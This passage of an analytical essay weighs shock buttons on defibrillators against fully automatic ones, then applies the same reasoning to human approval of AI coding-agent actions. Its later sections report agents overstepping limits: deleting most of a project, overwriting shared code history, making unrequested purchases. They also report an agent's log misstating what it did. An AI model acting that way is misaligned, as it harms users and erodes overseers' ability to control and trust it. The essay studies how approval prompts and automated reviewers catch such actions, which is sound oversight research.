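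Two smaller series suggest the same. Loma-Osorio, Nuñez and colleagues (2017), in *The Girona Territori Cardioprotegit Project*, had full information on 188 uses of public AEDs in the Spanish province of Girona. The devices never advised a shock for a non-shockable rhythm, so there was no mistaken shock advice for the button to stop. They missed 8 of 47 shockable rhythms. In a set of Polish recordings described in *Community Cardiac Arrest as a Challenge for Emergency Medical Services in Poland*, 24 of the 26 patients with ventricular fibrillation at the first analysis got a shock. The other two may not have got one because nobody pressed the button or because the device didn't advise it.

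### What each error costs a patient in cardiac arrest

Counting errors settles the matter only if a missing shock and a needless one do equal harm. They don't.

Neither study that followed needless shocks found much visible damage. Zijlstra and colleagues report that only two of the needless shocks in their study changed the patient's rhythm. Calle and colleagues saw no rhythm deteriorate after any of the 15 in theirs, and assumed that the shocks had done no significant harm. With only 15 shocks, however, there would be a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no deterioration even if 18% of such shocks made the rhythm worse. A stable rhythm also doesn't rule out subtler harm, such as harm from interrupting chest compressions to give the shock.

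The toll is low mainly because most of these patients' hearts were already failing to pump blood. In Girona, for example, 42% of the recorded rhythms were flat lines, which means the heart had already stopped and a shock couldn't stop it.

A needless shock can still do harm later, in hospital. Hulleman and colleagues point out that doctors seldom retrieve an AED's recording and usually take a shock as a sign that the patient had ventricular fibrillation. If the AED was wrong, they may choose the wrong treatment. The rhythm may affect, for example, whether they implant a defibrillator in a survivor.

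Missed shocks have more serious consequences. Calle and colleagues examined the 23 shockable rhythms that the AEDs in their study had missed, and judged that the missing or late shock mattered in six cases. Four of those patients survived with some neurological damage, one died without regaining consciousness, and the sixth patient's heart never started pumping again. The algorithm caused these failures, but a patient whose rescuer doesn't press the button also goes without a shock.

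A missed shock is not always fatal, because there is usually another chance to deliver one. *Initial Cardiac Rhythm and Rhythm Conversion Recorded by Public Access Defibrillators* (Hald, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that public AEDs analyse the rhythm every two to three minutes. The study matched AED recordings from 2016 to 2021 with the Danish cardiac arrest registry. Of the patients whose first recorded rhythm was shockable, 40% were alive after 30 days, compared with 5% of those whose first rhythm was non-shockable.

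These figures allow a rough estimate of how many deaths the button led to in the Dutch recordings. Suppose a patient has a 40% chance of survival and misses one shock. At the relative loss of 6% per minute that Stieglis and colleagues found, the chance falls to about 35% after two minutes and 33% after three. Over 41 lost shocks, that adds up to two or three deaths. If the patients never got another chance at a shock, the number could be as high as 16.

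Suppose each of the 18 needless shocks that people stopped would have been fatal, which is far worse than anything in the recordings. At a 5% chance of survival to begin with, stopping them would have saved about one life on average. So even on this assumption, which strongly favours the button, the 41 lost shocks led to more deaths than the 18 catches could have prevented.

The estimate is crude because some of the 41 lost shocks may have involved the same patient, or come late in a rescue, when the chance of survival was already low. In the Danish data, no patient with more than five shockable rhythms in a row survived.

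The 5% figure may also be too low for some patients who received wrong shock advice, because an earlier shock might have restored their pulse and the AED might then have misread the new rhythm. Of the 152 Danish patients with an initial shockable rhythm, 93 regained a pulse and 61 were alive after 30 days, which suggests that about two in three of those who regained a pulse survived. If three of the 18 stopped shocks would have hit patients who had regained a pulse, and would have killed all three, the button would have saved about as many lives as it lost. For that to happen, though, such shocks would have to be fatal far more often than the recordings suggest.

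For patients in cardiac arrest, the evidence on rhythm favours a fully automatic AED. The advantage is small because it comes from fewer than 4% of correct shock recommendations, and this comparison excludes the risk to people touching the patient.

### When the patient is not in cardiac arrest

The estimate is very different for someone who has only fainted. That person would almost certainly survive without the AED, so a single shock that sets off ventricular fibrillation could kill them.

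The Dutch Resuscitation Council's buying advice, *Overwegingen bij aanschaf van een AED* (Nederlandse Reanimatie Raad, 2020), considers a similar case. It warns that wrong advice from the device can lead to a shock for a patient who is still partly conscious, but also that the user of a semi-automatic AED may not press the button when told to. It judges that the advantages and disadvantages of semi-automatic and fully automatic AEDs more or less balance, and recommends neither. For patients in cardiac arrest, the Dutch recordings support the fully automatic type more clearly. The council's position is easier to defend if many people who receive an AED's pads are not in arrest.

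Some certainly are not, as the six SAM 360P patients show. They made up 13% of the 47 uses, and a human check would matter most for people like them. The analysis excluded them, so its single needless shock can't be used to estimate how often the device would shock someone with a pulse.

Studies of the algorithms suggest that they rarely advise a shock for a non-shockable rhythm. *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system* covers 3,144 decisions from 285 patients in cardiac arrest. The AED was right for every normal rhythm, roughly 99.7% of flat lines and roughly 99.3% of other non-shockable rhythms. In *Automated external defibrillator*, a study of children's cardiac arrests, the algorithm correctly advised no shock for all 114 normal rhythms and all 985 flat lines. It wrongly advised a shock for three of the 416 other non-shockable rhythms. A person who has fainted is more likely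 to have an orderly rhythm than one of these disturbed ones.

However, the children's study took its figures for normal rhythms and flat lines from recordings without interference. Someone who has fainted may stir, or bystanders may shake them, and the movement can distort a normal signal. The SAM 360P gave a "motion detected" warning in 16 of the 41 cardiac arrests, and in four of those the patient was regaining consciousness. The movement stopped after the warning in six cases and continued in four.

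The device's sensors therefore detected some of the information a bystander could provide independently, but a bystander could also see whether the patient had woken up or someone else was moving them.

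## Measure the delay and the risk to bystanders

A shock button can delay the shock even when it works as intended, because the user needs a moment to press it. If the user doesn't press it, the patient has to wait minutes for another chance. But the button also lets the user make sure that nobody is touching the patient before giving the shock. Researchers have compared AEDs with and without a shock button, mostly on manikins, to measure the delay and find out whether users make that check.

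### Which type gives the shock sooner

Beckers, Fries and colleagues (2005), in *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons*, found that a fully automatic AED was slower than a semi-automatic one, even though nobody had to find a button. They tested 236 medical students in Aachen, Germany, during their first weeks of study. Half used a training AED in semi-automatic mode, and half used the same model in fully automatic mode. Each student worked alone on a manikin while three instructors watched. The students were told only that the patient was unconscious, was not breathing and had no circulation, and that the device might help.

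The students took an average of 77.5 seconds to give the first shock with the semi-automatic AED and 85.2 seconds with the fully automatic one. A week later, after a 15-minute lecture on defibrillation but no further practice, they repeated the test with the same type of device. The averages fell to 55 and 59.6 seconds.

Part of the difference comes from a built-in warning period. In semi-automatic mode, the device was ready to shock 18 seconds after it began to analyse the rhythm, and an alarm sounded until the user pressed the button. In fully automatic mode, it gave the shock after 21 seconds, so a user who pressed the button within three seconds of the alarm starting was faster. Other fully automatic AEDs also have to delay the shock, because the warning must be long enough for slow people to move away.

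The warning period can explain a lead of three seconds at most, and only if students pressed the button instantly. The measured leads were 7.7 seconds in the test before the lecture and 4.6 seconds in the one after it. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that the warning doesn't fully explain the difference, and suggest that changing the timing of the voice prompts might give different results. Chance may also have contributed, since the students' times varied enough that the true lead could have been from about 3 to 12 seconds in the first test and 2 to 7 seconds in the second.

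In the second test, all 118 users of the semi-automatic AED gave a shock, but three of the 118 users of the fully automatic AED did not. The voice prompts confused these three, and they switched the device off while trying to press a shock button. Three cases could be due to chance, but they show that removing an authorisation step can prevent an action if people expect the step to be there. An organisation that switches from one type to the other should tell its staff what has changed.

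Instruction mattered more than the type of device. The students became 22 to 26 seconds faster between the two tests, several times the difference between the two modes. The improvement also seems to last. In *Retention of skills in medical students following minimal theoretical instructions* (Beckers, Fries and colleagues, 2007), 59 students took 77.7 seconds before such a lecture, 56.5 seconds after it and 59.9 seconds six months later.

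In a smaller Korean study, *Comparing the fully-automated external defibrillator and semi-automated external defibrillator used by laypersons* (Koh and Kim, 2013), 33 laypeople used both types of AED on a manikin after half an hour of teaching and a video. The average time to a shock was 54.5 seconds with the fully automatic AED and 64.8 seconds with the semi-automatic one, and 23 of the 33 preferred the fully automatic one.

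However, all 33 used the semi-automatic AED first, so they had some practice before using the automatic one. Practice alone could explain the ten-second difference in Korea, since the Aachen students sped up by more than twice as much from their first attempt to their second, although they also attended a lecture in between. Koh and Kim could have separated the effect of practice from that of the device by having half the group start with each AED.

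### The ambulance comparison

The largest difference in speed was measured in real rescues. *In-Field Comparison between Fully Automatic and Semi-Automatic Defibrillators* (Bocka and Swor, 1991) compared ambulance crews in neighbouring communities, some with fully automatic defibrillators and others with semi-automatic ones. Once the electrodes were properly in place, the fully automatic devices took 16.6 seconds to give a shock and the semi-automatic ones took 44.3. Of the patients treated with fully automatic devices, 26% survived to leave hospital, compared with none of those treated with semi-automatic ones.

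The difference in speed is too large to put down to chance, but the button may not account for all of it. The semi-automatic devices were also better at detecting ventricular fibrillation, and the two groups of devices may have charged differently. Morgan and colleagues' device from the 1980s, for example, charged only after the user pressed the button. A 28-second delay on old equipment is therefore weak evidence of how long a modern user takes to press a flashing button.

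The difference in survival is even harder to attribute to the button. *European Resuscitation Council Guidelines for Resuscitation 2015* (2015) says survival falls by 10% to 12% for each minute without a shock, or 3% to 4% if a bystander is doing CPR. Even if survival fell by 12 percentage points per minute, a delay of 28 seconds would reduce it from 26% to about 20%, not to zero, so something else must account for most of the difference.

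Chance is one possible explanation. The difference was large, at 26 percentage points, but the p-value was only 0.04, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise about 4% of the time if survival did not depend on the device. At least one of the groups must therefore have been small. For example, five survivors out of 19 patients in one group and none out of 14 in the other would give the same percentages and roughly the same p-value. In that case, two more survivors in the second group would have cut the difference to 12 percentage points.

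Bocka and Swor found similar response times, patient ages and proportions of witnessed arrests across the communities. But the communities may also have differed in how often bystanders started CPR, how skilled the crews were and how well the hospitals treated survivors, which could have affected survival. The researchers did not randomly assign devices to crews, and with only a few communities, one good hospital could make a device look effective. They concluded only that the two types of device needed further comparison.

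### Whether users clear the patient

The strongest argument for the button is that the person pressing it can see whether anyone is touching the patient. Hosmans, Maquoi and colleagues (2008), in *Safety of fully automatic external defibrillation*, tested whether people use this information. They randomly assigned 176 untrained laypeople to a fully automatic or semi-automatic version of the same AED model. In the simulated rescue, a bystander was touching the manikin's upper arm. The researchers later checked on video whether either person was touching the manikin when the shock came.

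Technical problems ruled out 11 cases, and another 15 participants did not follow the protocol. That left 150:

| At the moment of the shock | Fully automatic AED (68 users) | Semi-automatic AED (82 users) |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander not touching | 25 (37%) | 19 (23%) |
| Neither rescuer nor bystander touching | 23 (34%) | 15 (18%) |
| At least one of them touching | 45 (66%) | 67 (82%) |

The rescuers were clear in 97 of the 150 cases (65%), with no difference between the devices. The bystander was in danger more often. In 63 of the 82 semi-automatic cases, the rescuer pressed the button while the bystander was still touching the manikin. The button's catch rate for this danger was therefore 23%, even though the bystander's hand was in plain view on the manikin's arm.

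This is the kind of independent information an authorisation step needs, and it was available at the right moment, but it didn't change what most people did. A person who has just heard an instruction to press a flashing button may focus on the button and not on the people nearby. Hosmans and colleagues suggest that users of the semi-automatic AED interacted less with the bystander, and that the extra instructions from the fully automatic device may also have helped its users. If the instructions did help, a semi-automatic AED might become safer by giving the same ones.

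The evidence that the fully automatic AED is safer is weaker than the evidence that the button failed. For the bystander alone, the difference between the devices could easily be due to chance (p = 0.07). The difference for both people together was clearer (p = 0.03), but the true advantage could be anywhere from about 1 to 30 percentage points. Exclusions may also have affected this comparison. If the two groups were about equal at the start, roughly 20 cases were excluded from the automatic group and only six from the semi-automatic group. These doubts do not change the finding that 67 of 82 people pressed the button when someone was touching the manikin.

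Two more studies suggest that removing the button doesn't make people less safe. In *A study comparing the usability of fully automatic versus semi-automatic defibrillation* (Monsieurs, Vogels and colleagues, 2005), untrained nursing students made fewer safety errors with the fully automatic AED. In Aachen, before the lecture, 92.4% of students gave a shock safely with the semi-automatic AED and 95.8% with the fully automatic one. Those rates are much higher than in Hosmans and colleagues' study, probably because the Aachen students had no bystander to move and only had to keep clear themselves.

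People can be careless with a manikin because they know that no real current will flow. In a real emergency, rescuers might take more care, or they might be too frightened to look around. Anyone who claims that either the fully automatic AED or the one with a shock button is safer needs good evidence from real rescues, although many people already assume that the button protects bystanders.

### How dangerous it is to touch the patient

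Injuries from touching a patient during a shock seem to be rare. Smyth, van Goor and colleagues (2025), in *European Resuscitation Council Guidelines 2025*, rate the risk to rescuers from an accidental shock as low, based on an international review that found very few reports of harm but also little research. The council's 2015 guidelines mention an earlier review that reported 29 adverse events linked to defibrillation. The causes included misuse, faulty devices and accidental shocks during training or maintenance, so a check before the shock could not have prevented all of these events.

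If people touch the patient as often in real rescues as they did in Hosmans and colleagues' simulation, either most contact does little harm or many injuries go unreported. Real rescuers may also be better at keeping people away. Nobody has counted contacts and injuries in the same set of rescues, so the number of injuries a perfect check would prevent is unknown.

Rescuers should still make sure that nobody is touching the patient. But the button protects bystanders only when its user looks before pressing it, and it can prevent only injuries that would have happened without it.

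### A small average delay can hide a long wait

Most of the comparisons above concern a few seconds for every patient. A missed press is different, because it costs a few patients much longer. Suppose AEDs advise a needed shock for 1,000 patients, and 5.4% of them don't get it, which is the share of all shock advice that went undelivered in the Dutch recordings. Each of these patients then gets a shock at the next analysis two minutes later:

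1,000 × 5.4% = 54 patients  
54 × 120 seconds = 6,480 seconds  
6,480 ÷ 1,000 = about 6.5 seconds per advised shock

In this example, the 6.5-second average combines 946 patients who wait no extra time with 54 who wait two minutes. Approval times for an AI agent can follow the same pattern, with most permission prompts answered in seconds and one left unanswered overnight.

Researchers can easily overlook these long waits if they time only the shocks that people deliver. In Aachen, ten of the 236 students gave no shock in the first test, which ran for up to four minutes. The longest recorded time was 178 seconds, so the averages evidently left those ten out. Anyone comparing two devices should therefore report the share of missed shocks alongside the average time.

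Japanese data show what minutes of delay mean for patients. Kiyohara, Nishiyama and colleagues (2019), in *The association between public access defibrillation and outcome*, used a national registry to study 2,282 people who collapsed in public between 2013 and 2015. Someone witnessed each collapse, the patient had a shockable rhythm, and a public AED gave the shock. The researchers measured how many were alive after one month with good brain function:

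| Time from collapse to shock | Alive after one month with good brain function |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 62% |
| 6–10 minutes | 48% |
| 11–15 minutes | 38% |
| 16–20 minutes | 30% |
| 21–25 minutes | 7% |
| More than 26 minutes | None |

Over the first 20 minutes, the proportion fell by about a fifth from each five-minute band to the next. This is a relative fall of roughly 5% a minute, close to the 6% that Stieglis and colleagues found in the Netherlands. After 20 minutes it fell much faster, so a patient may lose most of their remaining chance if a press is missed late in a rescue. The study is observational, and patients who got a quick shock may also have had other advantages, such as someone nearby who started CPR at once.

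If the chance of survival falls by 6% a minute, a patient who starts at 50% has a 44% chance after two minutes. Among the 54 patients who miss a shock in the example, that drop would cause about three additional deaths. Delaying all 1,000 patients by 6.5 seconds would cause about as many, but the remedy is different. Making every user one second faster would save about 950 seconds, while halving the number of missed shocks would save 3,240.

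If shocks killed rescuers or bystanders at a rate close to this estimate of three per 1,000 patients, reports of such deaths would hardly be so rare. The button is therefore unlikely to save more lives than are lost through missed presses, especially since Hosmans and colleagues' results suggest that it would not prevent many rescuer or bystander deaths.

However, a fully automatic AED would not save the whole 6.5 seconds. Operators failed to deliver the shock in only 33 of the 59 Dutch cases, and preventing only those would save about 3.6 seconds per advised shock. The automatic device's warning period would use up some of that time:

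| Cause of delay | Patients affected per 1,000 | Delay for each | Average over all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator fails to deliver the shock | About 30 | 2 minutes | 3.6 seconds |
| Any undelivered shock | 54 | 2 minutes | 6.5 seconds |
| Extra warning time in the Aachen device | 1,000 | Up to 3 seconds | Up to 3 seconds |
| Full difference in Aachen after the lecture | 1,000 | 4.6 seconds | 4.6 seconds |

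The two types of AED therefore take similar times to deliver a shock, and a long warning could cancel the advantage of not relying on someone to press the button. This weakens the case for fully automatic AEDs based on the Dutch recordings, because the analysis covered whether a shock followed but not how many seconds it took. A device could in principle let the user press the button as soon as everyone is clear, and deliver the shock automatically if nobody presses it within a few seconds. For anyone who hesitates, this would replace authorisation with a chance to veto, so the device would need a clear way to stop the shock.

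### What the 2025 guidelines recommend

European and international guidelines leave open the choice between the two types of defibrillator. Smyth and colleagues describe both but recommend neither over the other. With either type, they advise rescuers to make sure nobody is touching the patient and to restart chest compressions immediately after the shock.

They do write that simulation studies suggest fully automatic AEDs improve safety, reduce errors and shorten the time to a shock, citing only Hosmans and colleagues and Monsieurs and colleagues. Those studies give some support to the claim about safety, but the claim about time needs qualifying because the Aachen students were faster with the button in both tests. The council was more cautious in 2015, when it described Hosmans and colleagues' result as showing that safety "was not compromised" and warned that there were no human data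 to show whether the manikin findings applied in practice.

The International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation, whose evidence reviews inform the European guidelines, does not include the choice between the two types in its 2025 topics. *2025 International Consensus on Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation and Emergency Cardiovascular Care Science* (Bray, Smyth and colleagues, 2025) covers 33 questions, including whether to lock AED cabinets, how well drones can deliver AEDs and where to put the pads. The committee makes new treatment recommendations only after a systematic review, so the omission does not mean that it has found the two types equally good. Until a large study compares them in real rescues, a buyer has to judge the particular model, including how long its warning lasts and whether untrained people understand its prompts.

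## Measure how often people catch a dangerous AI action

Doctors can check a shock decision against the AED's recording, but a company that runs AI agents seldom knows which of the actions people approved were dangerous unless something breaks. Researchers can instead run a seeded test, in which they place a harmless imitation of a dangerous request among real ones and record whether the person approves it.

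Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of this kind with 1,053 people. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and Claude Code is its AI agent for programmers. In manual mode, Claude Code shows a permission prompt before it runs a command or changes a file. In auto mode, a separate AI model reviews the agent's proposed actions and allows or blocks them instead.

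### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired professional testers through a research vendor for what it presented as a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous. The automated reviewer judged the same commands.

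The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%, and the reviewer blocked 937, or 89%. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers stopped only 6 that the reviewer allowed. It follows that both caught 137 commands and neither caught 110.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
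| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a company already uses the automated reviewer, adding a person who behaves like these testers raises the number of dangerous commands stopped from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. Adding the reviewer when the company has only the person raises the number from 143 to 943.

The person adds even less than the two catch rates suggest. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the reviewer blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been independent, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the reviewer allowed, instead of 6. The commands that the reviewer missed were apparently harder for people to catch too, much as a distorted heart signal can mislead both an AED and a paramedic reading the same trace.

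The testers also did worse later in a session, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. The reviewer's catch rate stayed level. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start, so habit is a likely but unproven cause of the drop.

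### What the experiment leaves open

The testers had little to lose, and someone whose own files are at risk might read each prompt more carefully. But even if that tripled the catch rate, it would reach only 41%, less than half the reviewer's. In other ways, the test should have been easier than real work. The testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas an agent's real mistakes often look like reasonable steps.

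The researchers also chose the commands, which may have resembled the ones Anthropic had designed the reviewer to block. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives results for an earlier version of the reviewer on 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted. The reviewer missed nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" some proposed code changes, and the reviewer might treat this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. The user knows what they meant, while the reviewer has to infer it, and a tester carrying out somebody else's task has much less of this knowledge. The six extra catches may therefore understate how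 many more dangerous actions users could catch on their own projects, if they read the approval prompt.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, since it sells Claude Code and published them to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Still, it advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems (the ones a business's customers rely on) themselves rather than use auto mode. It also conceded in an earlier article that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who already checks every action carefully.

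### What users approve at work

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported earlier in 2026. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 99% of prompts if 99 in 100 were harmless.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval before starting work, compared with 3% of permission prompts. They evidently read some of what an agent shows them. But users can reject a plan simply because they prefer a different approach, so the gap can't be attributed to care alone. Plans are also easier to judge because they describe the work in ordinary language and users know what they wanted.

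These rates allow the same calculation as for the shock button. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions and ten are dangerous. At the testers' catch rate, a person would stop one or two of the ten. At the 3% rejection rate, they would refuse about 300 actions altogether, nearly all harmless. Some of those refusals would be sensible, such as when the user had changed their mind, but the rest would needlessly block harmless actions.

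The automated reviewer would stop about nine of the ten. It would also block about 40 harmless actions if it performs like its earlier version, which blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's staff. A wrong block usually causes little trouble, because the agent tries another way of doing the task.

Many users avoid permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were very broad. About 5% of users allowed any command, and another 43% had rules such as one allowing any Python program, which can do almost anything a command can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. If dangerous actions are as common in those sessions as in others, a 13.6% catch rate at the prompt means people stop only about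 10% of dangerous actions overall.

Programmers report similar habits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents about how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Of these developers, 64% often did so for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

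Developers who carefully checked the code an agent wrote were not much more careful about its actions. Of those who reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance. Careful code review can't make up for approving actions this way, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

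Knowing about the danger didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved some type of action without close review, against 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more casually. Developers on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, also reported more approvals without close review for six of the seven types of action. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

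### Harm in flagged sessions

Low catch rates matter only if dangerous actions occur. Anthropic looked for them in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to let it analyse their data. An AI model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how much harm the agent's actions did, with 7 for damage such as deleting rows from a production database and 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company. It also graded, from 0 to 10, how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

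Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least level 7 that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions. Anthropic found this gap at every severity level it tested.

Both percentages leave out the sessions that the safety systems didn't flag, so they don't show that auto mode causes less harm. Suppose people run 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flag 100 of the manual sessions and 300 of the automatic ones. Then 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions is about six seriously harmful sessions, and 2.4% of the flagged automatic sessions is about seven. Auto mode would have the lower percentage but slightly more seriously harmful sessions.

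Users also chose the mode themselves at the time. Anthropic recommends manual approval for risky work on a production system, and users who follow that advice put the sessions with the most potential for damage in the manual group. An AED company that supplied only the sickest patients would have the same problem comparing its survival rate with a rival's. The figures do show that serious harm can get past manual approval, but the seeded test is much better evidence of which method catches more, because people and the reviewer judged the same commands.

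### How approval failed in reported cases

Public reports give more detail on what happens when approval fails. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. The title refers to "YOLO mode", users' nickname for letting an agent act without asking. Most of the reports came from a website where programmers record software faults, and others came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US database of security flaws. They covered 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that had not yet caused harm.

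The researchers found that user review failed in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of those, actions went ahead under automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. These add up to 111, so six reports involved both. Mistakes by the AI model contributed to 168 reports, and weak protection in the surrounding software contributed to 218.

In one case, a user of the coding agent Cursor turned off its protection against deletions so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user's only options had been to keep a protection that blocked useful work or to have none.

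The reports can't be used to calculate a catch rate. Users have little reason to write about refusing a dangerous command, because nothing breaks, so the collection contains the failures but hardly any successes. It may also overrepresent dramatic losses. But the reports do show that approval often fails before anyone can read a prompt. A seeded test would miss the 80 cases of automatic approval, because a person who has turned off the prompts never sees the planted command.

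### Why people approve what they should stop

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects these failures with decades of research on automation. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Complacency is becoming less watchful of a system that usually works. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when a person has to approve many actions, nearly all of them harmless. Fatigue takes time to develop, whereas automation bias can affect a person's response to the first prompt.

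Fatigue explains only a small part of the seeded test's result. If all 1,053 testers had done as well as those who saw the dangerous command early, they would have stopped about 179 commands, 36 more than they did, and still approved the other 874. Most of the misses therefore had a cause other than fatigue, unless the testers arrived already tired of permission prompts from other work.

One cause is that errors are rare, so checking seldom finds one. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) ran a laboratory experiment that shows how fast attention can fade. They gave 36 people six small programming tasks each, with an agent writing the code. The code had a hidden defect but passed the visible checks in two tasks, failed those checks in two, and was correct in two. Participants judged finished code rather than permission prompts, but they also had to decide when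 to look closely.

Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. They fixed 12 of 24 when the hidden defect came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. A single success may have been enough to make people relax, although the 11 tasks came from only six participants. A programmer who has approved 50 harmless commands in a row has had far more reassurance than one success provides.

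Participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round of tasks and 51% in the second, after learning how their earlier solutions had done. Practice may also have contributed to the improvement. Users of real agents seldom learn how their approvals turned out, because a bad approval may have no visible effect for weeks.

Commands can also be unreadable. Zhong and colleagues describe a user who asked OpenAI's agent Codex to replace one word in a file. The prompt displayed a dense line of code that checked whether the file existed, made the change and searched for the result. A short command can be just as hard to judge. A command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. The prompt doesn't show the script's contents, so even a user who reads every word can't tell whether the command is safe.

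Presenting an agent's work more clearly may not help people catch many more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display for an agent that carries out tasks on the web. The display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than they had been with the old display. The study was too small to rule out a modest improvement in accuracy.

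The last cause is that people trust the agent's own account of its work. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant asked the agent to order a pizza and add some extras. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the shopping basket, but looking at the basket would have shown that it contained only two.

Experienced programmers take the same shortcut. The developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely watched an agent while it worked. When they reviewed the result, many treated the agent's plan as a reliable record of what it had done. Their closer attention to plans is therefore less reassuring, because an agent can propose a sensible plan and then run a command that wasn't in it.

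People can't easily tell when their own checking has failed. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants missed the hidden defect and rated their confidence in 43 tasks, and in 34 of these they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent on a task was a better indicator of whether they had missed the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though they must have spent some of the extra time on the repair.

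### When people catch more

People can do much better than the professional testers in the right conditions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people who did not work in the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass nobody had asked for. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount.

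The 34 people who had to approve every action stopped 59.6% of the unrequested ones and let through 94.1% of the necessary ones. In total, they stopped 142 unrequested actions and about 22 necessary ones, a ratio of more than six to one. By contrast, people using AEDs in the Dutch recordings missed more than two needed shocks for every needless one they prevented.

The result looks so good partly because unrequested actions made up 39% of the total. If only ten in every 1,000 actions were unrequested, people would stop six of them and refuse 58 necessary ones at the same rates. They would probably stop fewer, because they would get used to harmless prompts. The simulated day took only a few minutes, so people had little time to become fatigued.

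An unrequested action isn't necessarily dangerous, either. Of the 34 people, 30 approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers might welcome. Only seven approved a public post announcing that the user was away. People seemed to refuse more often when they could see how the action might harm them, and a plain description lets them see this.

These participants spent about 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or eight seconds each. At that pace, a person would need 22 hours to review the 10,000 actions in the earlier example. With the professional testers' catch rate, they would stop one or two of the ten dangerous ones.

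Reducing the number of prompts did not raise the catch rate in Yan's experiment. For a second group of 44 people, an AI model approved eight of the necessary actions and sent the other ten actions to the person for review, including all seven unrequested ones. This group stopped 53.9% of the unrequested actions, slightly fewer than the group that reviewed every action. Fewer prompts saved time but did not by themselves make people more suspicious of those that remained. They might reduce fatigue more over a full working day.

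A third group of 35 people first set a rule for each of four kinds of action: always allow, always ask or never allow. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about, compared with 40% in the group that had set no rules. It is unclear why, and the comparison isn't exact because the third group was asked only about the kinds of action they had set to "ask". But people who say they want a machine to ask first may still approve most of the actions it asks about. All three groups reported feeling in control.

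Supervision can also work by making people quick to stop the agent. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised an agent on websites with manipulative designs, such as those that steer visitors into unwanted purchases. When supervising, they were less likely to fall for the designs in 14 of 16 tasks. They often avoided the designs by ending the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, so some of this protection probably meant losing actions too. They also concentrated on the agent's chosen path and noticed less of the rest of the page.

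Another way to improve results is to have the agent propose fewer bad actions. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites in a study of 48 people. The agent took fewer problematic actions when people supervised it through a plan, but their ability to intervene once such an action was in front of them did not improve as much. An organisation that measures only the remaining harm could therefore credit its reviewers with catching errors that the agent never made.

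### Habit and hesitation

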